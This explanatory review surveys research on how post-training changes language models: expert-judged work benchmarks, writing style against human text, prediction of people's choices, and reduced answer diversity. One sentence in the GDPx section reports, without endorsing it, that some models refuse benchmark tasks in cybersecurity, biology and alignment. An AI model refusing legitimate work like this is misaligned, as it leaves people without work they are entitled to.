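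Laboratory test results don't depend on anyone's opinion. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more of the three conditions. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They did barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The British tutors, who knew their subject and could see the pupil's replies, were much better placed to tell a good draft from a bad one.

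The Nigerian study does not measure whether patients got better, since only the physicians treated them. But it shows that two blind comparisons of the same work can disagree, depending on whether the judges know the patient or have only the written records, as the reviewers in the Penda study did.

### Professional work at a computer

Much professional work involves no patient or pupil and produces a document that somebody can inspect, so a blind comparison should come closer to real use there. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this on a large scale in *GDPval*. They had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and property management. Each task comes with reference files and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.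 Professionals take an average of seven hours to complete one.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and the professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. In September 2025, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. An update to *GDPval* for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference reported roughly 74% for the best model. Both figures include ties, whereas Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, shows only wins by default.

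These comparisons leave out part of the job. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a brief is the right approach. The tasks also allow no second draft after feedback. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. OpenAI estimates that models finish the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but this estimate excludes the time someone spends checking the result and fitting it into other work.

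Both appearance and substance influenced the ratings. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told it to check its layout and calculations, let it download files from the web, and had a GPT-5 judge select the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared, and the prompting raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would care about black squares too, but the higher win rate is weak evidence that GPT-5 had become better at analysis or engineering.

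### Preferred, but not successful

*GDPx*, a benchmark from November 2026, gives a very different impression. In it, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, and built the tasks with 14 specialist data companies. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the launch scoreboard with 12.0%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

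*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November the best score had risen to 19.3%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%. Safety filters lower some of these scores because certain models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but these refusals can't explain the results in finance and law.

The models in GDPx are newer than those in GDPval, so their age can't explain the contrast either. Part of the explanation is that GDPval samples ordinary professional work, while Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that would still separate the best models. They describe how much expertise it takes to write a task that such models solve less than a fifth of the time. The rest of the explanation is that GDPval compares a model's work with a person's, while GDPx measures whether the model succeeds. In law and finance,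 a task is also graded pass or fail by default, whereas HealthBench, for example, gives partial credit.

A model can do at least as well as a person in most comparisons and still rarely produce work that meets every requirement. Suppose a contract has to meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 90% of the time and a lawyer 85% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. The model's contract would meet at least as many requirements as the lawyer's in about 77% of comparisons, but it would meet all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The lawyer's contract would meet all 20 about 4% of the time.

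A model that scores 12% or 19% could therefore still equal or beat professionals. To find out, researchers would have to give professionals the same tasks under the same conditions. Which measure matters more depends on the work. A market report with a weak paragraph is still useful, but a chip with one faulty connection may be scrap. Where every part has to be right, matching an expert's first draft may not be enough, because firms usually have a colleague check that draft.

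None of these results isolates the effect of RLHF. The performance of the models in GDPval and GDPx also depends on many other things, including larger base models, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, training in reasoning, and tools for searching, running code and handling files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that increasing reasoning effort alone improved the performance of o3 and GPT-5 on GDPval.

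The model users prefer can also be the less successful one. Many users praised Gemini 4 Neon and complained about GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Kan and colleagues report that Neon scored 10.1% on GDPx, about half of Astra's score. They think users were mostly responding to how pleasant a model is to work with, and agree that OpenAI's newest models are "extremely unpleasant". They attribute this to OpenAI's heavy use of reinforcement learning and poor examples for instruction tuning. This is a guess from outside the company, but it fits a model whose training rewarded finishing hard tasks more than being agreeable.

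## Do the answers read like human writing?

Assistants' answers mostly don't read like human writing in their default style. Programs that count grammatical features can usually tell the writing of assistants from 2024 from human writing, and studies from 2026 found similar differences in other models. Base models write more like people than the assistants built from them, so post-training seems to cause much of the difference. The difference is avoidable, though. After researchers trained GPT-4o on individual authors' books, detection software rarely recognised its imitations of those authors as AI-written, and expert readers preferred them to imitations by trained writers.

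### Continuing a human text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared model and human writing using 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts and television scripts to academic articles. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave six models the first passage and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage, using 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber.

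GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. These clauses use an "-ing" verb to add another action to a sentence. One of GPT-4o's sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." A person describing the same fight might say "Bryan's too quick for him. Show keeps swinging and missing."

It also used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. The larger tuned Llama used four in one sentence when it wrote that certain schemes could help "reduce deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" and encourage sustainable consumption. With verbs instead, the sentence might begin "Under these schemes, people cut down fewer trees". Both features pack a lot of information into a sentence, which suits an encyclopaedia better than a podcast.

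The models' vocabulary was just as distinctive. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are normal in fiction but stand out in a newspaper or a television script.

The base versions of Llama used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions differed from human rates in much the same direction as GPT-4o. Model size made little difference. A classifier that assigned each text to one of the seven sources was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It labelled only 4.2% of model texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as a model's.

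A simpler classifier, which had to tell human text from one model's text at a time, was about 75% accurate for the base Llamas and at least 93% for most of the other models. Chance would be 50%, so even the base models did not write exactly like people. The accuracy of these classifiers also depends on the kind of text, and it fell considerably on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5.

### What the Llama comparison isolates

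Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change in style to instruction tuning, but they use the term for everything that separates a base Llama from its tuned version. Each pair shares a base model, so the comparison is good evidence that post-training as a whole changed the style. But Llama 3's post-training included direct preference optimisation and safety training as well as instruction tuning, and the comparison can't show which was responsible.

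It shows even less about GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released a base version. GPT-4o's habits could come from its original training data, its post-training or both. All six models date from 2024, so their exact rates may not apply to current assistants.

The task also favors base models, since they were trained only to continue text. A text can match human writing in how often it uses certain features and still be bad. The smaller base Llama used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text.

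### Did raters ask for these words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing human feedback itself. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

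Next they tested whether people like such words. For each of 30 topics, they chose two abstracts written by the tuned Llama that were similar in length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. They left out well-known examples like "delve", which readers might recognise. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 participants there, mostly in Africa. They excluded careless participants, and the rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

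That is a slight preference, but RLHF can amplify slight preferences. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10 to 1. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 1.10 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. Raters' choices could therefore make these words much more common. They probably wouldn't explain an 80-fold rise in "nuanced" on their own, unless the penalty was far weaker or raters especially liked that word. Juzek and Ward show that human feedback could push a model in this direction, but they had no access to the choices Meta used.

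### Other kinds of text and another language

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar continuation test with 16 models in English and Czech. They combined Biber's features into broader dimensions, such as whether a text is conversational or informational. People's style also drifts within a text, so they measured each model's shift relative to the natural variation between the two halves of the human texts.

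In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style. Its overall shift in style was about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, while most assistants wrote in a more informational style than the original. Continuing a memoir about learning what hope means, Llama wrote of "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line." GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving" and used many adjectives that the memoir's author had not.

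The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, differed about as much from human Czech as the worst models did from human English. The small share of Czech in training data may explain this. It is unknown whether post-training made the shifts larger, because neither of these two base models could write usable Czech.

An assistant's style also depends partly on its instructions. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long prompt that ChatGPT used by default in 2023. With that prompt, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short prompt, although its parameters had not changed.

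Continuing a text is an unusual way to use an assistant, and the opening passage already shows the style to copy. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, instead described a situation and asked for a suitable text. They tested seven tuned open models on five registers, the varieties of language that suit particular situations: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and BBC news. They measured the distance between human and model texts with

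$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(h,h')} + \overline{k(m,m')} - 2\,\overline{k(h,m)}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are human texts, $m$ and $m'$ are model texts, and $k$ scores how similar two texts are on 67 of Biber's features. The bars denote averages over pairs of texts. The distance is zero if a human text and a model text are, on average, as similar as two texts from the same source.

Two samples of human texts were almost always within about 0.0025 of each other. Every model's texts were further than that from the human texts in every register. Putting up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little and never brought a model into the human range. The models again used participial clauses and nominalisations too often nearly everywhere, except in stories by the Qwen models.

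No model came closest to human writing in every register. The Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B in academic and how-to writing, so a single score for "human-likeness" would hide these differences. Apertus had fewer tuning examples than Llama 3.3 and was closer to human writing in four registers, so Nieth and colleagues suspect that heavier instruction tuning makes a model less human-like. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the study included no base models.

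### Two generations of models

If tuning causes the difference, newer assistants may write less like people than older base models did. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) used opening paragraphs of New York Times articles to compare base models from before late 2023 with newer tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

| Source | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
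|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |

The journalists' writing barely changed, but short sentences almost vanished from the models' writing. The journalists used the widest range of grammatical constructions, the older models a narrower one, and the newer models the narrowest. This agrees with *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025), which found systematic grammatical differences between the newspaper and the older models. Base models are therefore closer to human writing but do not reproduce it.

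The newer models also avoided names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Gude and colleagues suggest that this results from training against false statements. A news report that names nobody cannot name the wrong person. If Gude and colleagues are right, developers made the text less like journalism by trying to make it more reliable.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because the base and tuned models also differed in age and prompt. The base models received only a headline and three opening words to continue. The tuned models were told to write a single paragraph, with a suggested length of two or three sentences. A journalist given the tuned models' instructions might well write longer sentences.

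### When tuning has little effect, or the opposite one

Post-training does not always add the well-known habits of AI writing, such as em dashes and markdown formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays each. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the tuned model used none. Headings, bullet points and other markdown formatting fell from 28 instances to 5. The test was small, and the base model used only four dashes in total. The human essays averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, so losing its few dashes moved Llama further from the human average.

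Dash use varied widely among other developers' models. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 dashes per 1,000 words, while the later GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Individual human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so a dash is poor evidence that a model wrote a particular text.

*Not X, but When* (2026) found a similar split in Mandarin for a contrast resembling the English "not X, but Y". People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Ten of 12 versions of open models used it less than 0.5 times, even though most of these versions were instruction-tuned and some were also preference-tuned. The habit probably comes from something particular to the commercial models, since ordinary post-training does not always produce it.

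*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes more generally that tuning makes model text less like human text. In four pairs of base and tuned models, the frequencies of 24 surface features, such as lists and stock phrases, did not diverge significantly more from those in human text after tuning. This is only weak evidence that tuning has no effect, because average divergence rose in three of the four pairs. In one pair it rose almost 13-fold, but the features varied so much that even this increase was not statistically significant.

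Mahapatra also illustrates why matching human frequencies is a poor goal by itself. Training a small model with a strong push towards randomness brought its average feature frequency closer to that of human text, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose 16-fold.

Tuning can bring models closer to people in how they respond to a conversation partner. People tend to reuse the grammar they have just heard. After "I gave you the book", a speaker is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured this reuse in eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models that replaced one speaker in existing English dialogues.

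Every tuned model's replies shared more grammatical structures with the previous turn than the original human replies did. The tuned models' replies also shared more with it than those of their base versions. This was because the tuned models' replies contained more structures overall, which also gave them more in common with unrelated turns, and not because they mirrored the previous turn excessively.

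With the amount of structure held constant, the order reversed, and the base models' odds of reusing a structure were roughly two to two and a half times the human odds. Five tuned models were modestly above the human level, and three were indistinguishable from it. But tuning also changes the amount of structure, so a reader would still notice the tuned models' fuller replies. Eberstadt does not identify which part of post-training caused the change.

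### Training on an author's books

The strongest evidence that the gap between model and human writing depends on the training target comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen, with no time limit.

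GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first did the same task from the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, as follows:

1. They bought the author's complete works and divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described the content of each passage.
3. They trained the copy to produce the original passage from the description and the author's name, leaving out the passage that the writers had to recreate.

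The 28 writers judged excerpts by one another and by the models without knowing the source. A group of 516 general readers with college degrees also judged the writers' and models' excerpts blind. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text. The shares for prompted models are approximate equivalents of the odds ratios given in the paper.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
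|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

General readers already thought the prompted models wrote slightly better than the trained writers. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges mostly praised texts that flowed or were easy to follow, which helps explain this preference. The experts paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and how a character's mind came across.

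Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict and removed most of the usual signs of AI writing. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the texts that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-generated, partly because these contained more clichés. This tendency largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

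The prompted and fine-tuned tests did not use exactly the same authors and models, but this does not explain the reversal. For 29 of the 30 authors, readers chose the AI text for its style more often after fine-tuning, and for 24 they chose it more often for its quality. How much an author had written made no clear difference.

These results count against the idea that the gap is inherent in language models, or that post-training removes the ability to write like a person. GPT-4o was already an assistant when the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate example answers. Instruction tuning does the same, and the researchers mainly changed the examples. Putting twenty samples in a prompt did not overcome the assistant's style, but training on whole books did. If the examples are another assistant's polished answers, the model will learn that assistant's style.

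The experiment does not show that a fine-tuned model can write a good novel, because the excerpts were short and the model did not have to decide what happened in them. The model also had the advantage of training on the author's complete works, while the writers had 20 samples and whatever they had read before. The writers were imitating someone else's voice, so the result is little evidence of how the model compares with their own best work. A detector that has learned to recognise the usual assistant style may also miss other differences from human writing.

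It is also unclear whether one model can write like a person and still be a good assistant. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the fine-tuned copies only on turning outlines into literary prose, not on answering questions. Someone worried about blood in their phlegm would probably not want a literary reply. A more useful target for an assistant would be good human answers of the kind each user needs. Z.ai aimed for roughly this when it added experts' answers to the training of GLM-5.

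## Do models vary, choose and err as people do?

Post-trained models usually predict people's choices worse than the base models behind them, but the average loss is small, and they predict better in some tasks, such as one-off games and choices between lotteries. Their answers to open-ended requests also tend to be alike. This similarity is easier to see than the loss in prediction but harder to judge, because researchers have rarely measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. Further training doesn't have to widen these gaps, since a model trained on people's recorded choices became better at predicting them.

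### Scoring models on what people did

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of model and human behaviour in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They invited researchers to contribute data from psychological experiments and turned each participant's session into a written transcript. Their collection, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The experiments include memory tests, gambles, moral dilemmas and spotting phishing emails. In one experiment, participants pressed one key for real words and another for made-up ones. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

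For every response, the researchers gave a model the transcript up to that point and recorded the probability it assigned to what the person did next. They then averaged the negative log-likelihood, the loss that instruction tuning minimises, over all the responses. A lower score means better prediction. To see how this differs from a test of knowledge, suppose that 20 out of 100 people wrongly reject "seaplane", and compare three models:

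| Probability the model gives to a wrong rejection | Average score | Responses that match the model's likelier option |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.69 | no likelier option |
| 1% | 0.93 | 80% |

The last model gives the correct answer, that "seaplane" is a word, the highest probability of any of the models. It still scores worse than a coin toss because it gives almost no probability to a person answering that "seaplane" is not a word.

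### A small loss that grows in newer models

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Averaged over experiments, the post-trained versions did worse than the base versions, by a Cohen's d of 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after training in reasoning and 0.07 after training to handle images. Cohen's d is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

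These effects are small by the convention in psychology, where even 0.2 counts as small. If the scores followed two bell curves 0.11 standard deviations apart, a random score from the base model would be better than a random score from the other about 53% of the time. But the effects are consistent, and the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The researchers left out the special markers that normally surround a user's message to an assistant, but this does not explain the base model's advantage, because the assistants did better without the markers.

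The gap also grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. For instruction-tuned versions, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean newer assistants predict people worse than older ones. The trend also comes from a single developer.

Post-training changes which option a model gives the highest probability. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the share of responses models predicted correctly fell after post-training. If post-training had only made models more certain, like the last model in the table, their most likely options would have stayed the same and that share would not have fallen. Excessive certainty may still account for some of the loss.

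The loss appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overrides them. If most people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle, a model that has learned to solve it will predict their responses badly.

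Describing the participant did not help the model predict what that person would do. The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the person's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Such descriptions may still make a model's answers look more realistic across a whole population.

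These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLHF. The "instruction-tuned" models are finished assistants, and several had also had preference tuning or reinforcement learning. AI systems supplied nearly all the preferences used for Olmo 3. The results are therefore good evidence about current post-training, but weak evidence about learning from people's judgements.

### When post-trained models predict people better

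The loss is not universal. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on economic games. In their bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other player accepts or refuses. The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to "accept" with what people did. The table counts the pairs in which each version predicted people better, excluding pairs with unusable predictions.

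| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of repeated game, all rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions from what people do towards what they ought to do. People often play a one-off game roughly as a textbook recommends, but after several rounds they also bluff, retaliate and remember how the other player treated them. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly or emotionally, hardly changed the results.

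In the one-off games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer than the base models' to the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with it was 0.41 for the post-trained models and 0.28 for the base models, while people's own choices correlated with it at 0.62. This pattern makes it unlikely that post-training simply damaged the models, since a damaged model should have done worse in every setting.

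### A GPT-3 model that made human mistakes

Some older evidence suggests the opposite. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, tested three versions of GPT-3: the original, one with instruction tuning and one with RLHF. The models had to complete sentences with the right verb, judge whether sentences were acceptable and answer questions about everyday events. The RLHF version's answers were significantly more like people's, including in their errors. It also tended to be uncertain where people disagreed with one another.

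*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (2025), by the same three researchers, gives more detail about the verb task. The models had to continue fragments such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often choose "are" here because the nearest noun is plural. The original GPT-3 was right 97% of the time on this kind of sentence, and the RLHF version 28%. Across nine kinds of sentence, the RLHF version's accuracy correlated strongly with people's (0.86), while the original model's did not (−0.04).

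In this case, answers became less accurate as they became more human-like. The researchers suggest, without direct evidence, that such errors already occur in web text and that the people who ranked answers may have favoured some of them without noticing.

### Model age, task or measure?

The GPT-3 result conflicts with that of Binz and colleagues, who found one of their largest losses in psycholinguistics. The models' age could partly explain the conflict, since the loss in Qwen2 was only 0.02 and GPT-3 is older still. But age can't fully explain it, because other studies of early models found no benefit from tuning, or a loss. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) used models to predict how long people take to read each word, which depends partly on how unexpected the word is. Instruction-tuned models often did worse than base models.

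*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the connections models make between words with readers' eye movements. On a scale where 100% is one reader's similarity to the group average, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 53.0% against native speakers. Its instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, scored 52.5% and 51.9%.

For the verb task, the GPT-3 comparison also involves only one pair of models, and they may differ in more than RLHF. OpenAI listed the RLHF version, text-davinci-003, in its later GPT-3.5 series, so the two may have different base models.

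The way researchers present a task is a more promising explanation. GPT-3 received only instructions and a sentence fragment, and base models are poor at following instructions. The original GPT-3 did worst on fragments such as "The dogs who ate the cake", which people found much easier than "The dog with the cats", so it may not have been doing the task as intended. In Psych-201, a base model can use a participant's earlier responses and continue the pattern. The bargaining results fit this explanation, because the base models fell behind in the first round, when they had no earlier choices to use. Shapira and colleagues attribute that reversal to people's behaviour instead, and both explanations could be right. Scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 session would help to separate them.

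Post-training can help or hurt even when models are asked direct questions. *Represented but misread* found that it made models worse on average at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. But several base models had judged negated statements poorly even though their internal states distinguished the true ones from the false, and post-training fixed their answers.

The choice of measure also matters. Suppose that 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose the safer option in three pairs of lotteries, and a model gives those options probabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%. The model has the order right, so its correlation with people's choices is almost perfect, but its log-likelihood is worse than a coin toss's on all three. This kind of overconfidence lowers a model's score in Psych-201 but can leave Shapira and colleagues' correlation almost unchanged. That may be why post-trained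 models did well on lotteries in Shapira and colleagues' study but lost ground in every domain in Psych-201.

A model can also resemble people in one respect and not in another. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports that instruction tuning brought models' internal states closer to recordings of brain activity but generally did not improve their predictions of people's reading times.

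Psych-201 is much stronger evidence than the GPT-3 study because it covers far more models, people and tasks. The GPT-3 study is still a useful exception, since it suggests that an assistant may imitate people better when given only an instruction.

### Fewer different answers

Predicting one person's next choice differs from producing the range of answers many people would give. If a thousand people each write a birthday poem for a colleague, they will produce a thousand different poems, some of them bad. If they all ask an assistant to write it instead, they may get much the same poem each time, even if each recipient likes it.

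Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF significantly reduced the diversity of a model's outputs. Shapira and colleagues and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) are among those that still cite this finding. Researchers often call such a loss "mode collapse" because the model's answers converge on the most common one.

Different models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a vector and measured the similarity between vectors, where a value near 1 means the answers are nearly the same in meaning. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases,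 DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison makes the convergence look larger than it is, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a vocabulary. They found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller than the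 first comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, while the rest used many rarer images. In answers from 15 newer models, a river appeared 80.5% of the time. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

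It's unclear how much more variety people would show. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, and a crowd of people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. There is indirect evidence from people who write with AI. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites findings that AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and that co-writing with InstructGPT made essays less diverse.

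*Artificial Hivemind* is also weak evidence about RLHF, because Jiang and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of training stages. They say that shared training data, alignment or text copied from other models could all be responsible.

### How a taste for the familiar reduces variety

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, proposes that human feedback could cause the loss through what it calls "typicality bias". As described in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. People may find familiar wording easier to read and accept.

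The effect follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's quality and a multiple $\alpha$ of the logarithm of its probability under the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Putting this reward into that solution, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

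If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out, and training raises their reference probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Typicality bias makes $\alpha$ positive, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. If there is no such bias, $\alpha$ is zero and the answers' proportions stay the same.

For example, suppose a reference model compares time to a river in 60% of answers, a weaver in 30% and a thief in 10%, and all three metaphors are equally good. Let $\alpha$ be 0.2 and $\beta$ be 0.1, so the power is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum gives 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The thief metaphor almost disappears, even though the raters' bias is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose the river over the weaver only 53% of the time, and over the thief 59% of the time.

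More comparisons would not solve this problem, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias. A stronger penalty would limit the increase in the river's share, which would rise only to 64% with $\beta$ at 1, but the model would also learn less about quality.

Errors in the reward model can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models followed people's ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer.

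A suitable prompt can often still elicit the rarer answers. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers at once and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

Asking for probabilities may be unnecessary. In a test reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), models listed up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked only for a list, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

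Rewording a request also reduces repetition somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test whether the metaphors were good.

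### Survey opinions

In an opinion survey, the variety of answers is the result that matters. If 55% of people in a town support a new bypass, a model that supports it every time agrees with the majority but makes the town look unanimous. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of the US public, and Shapira and colleagues summarise their finding as a collapse of opinion diversity towards specific groups.

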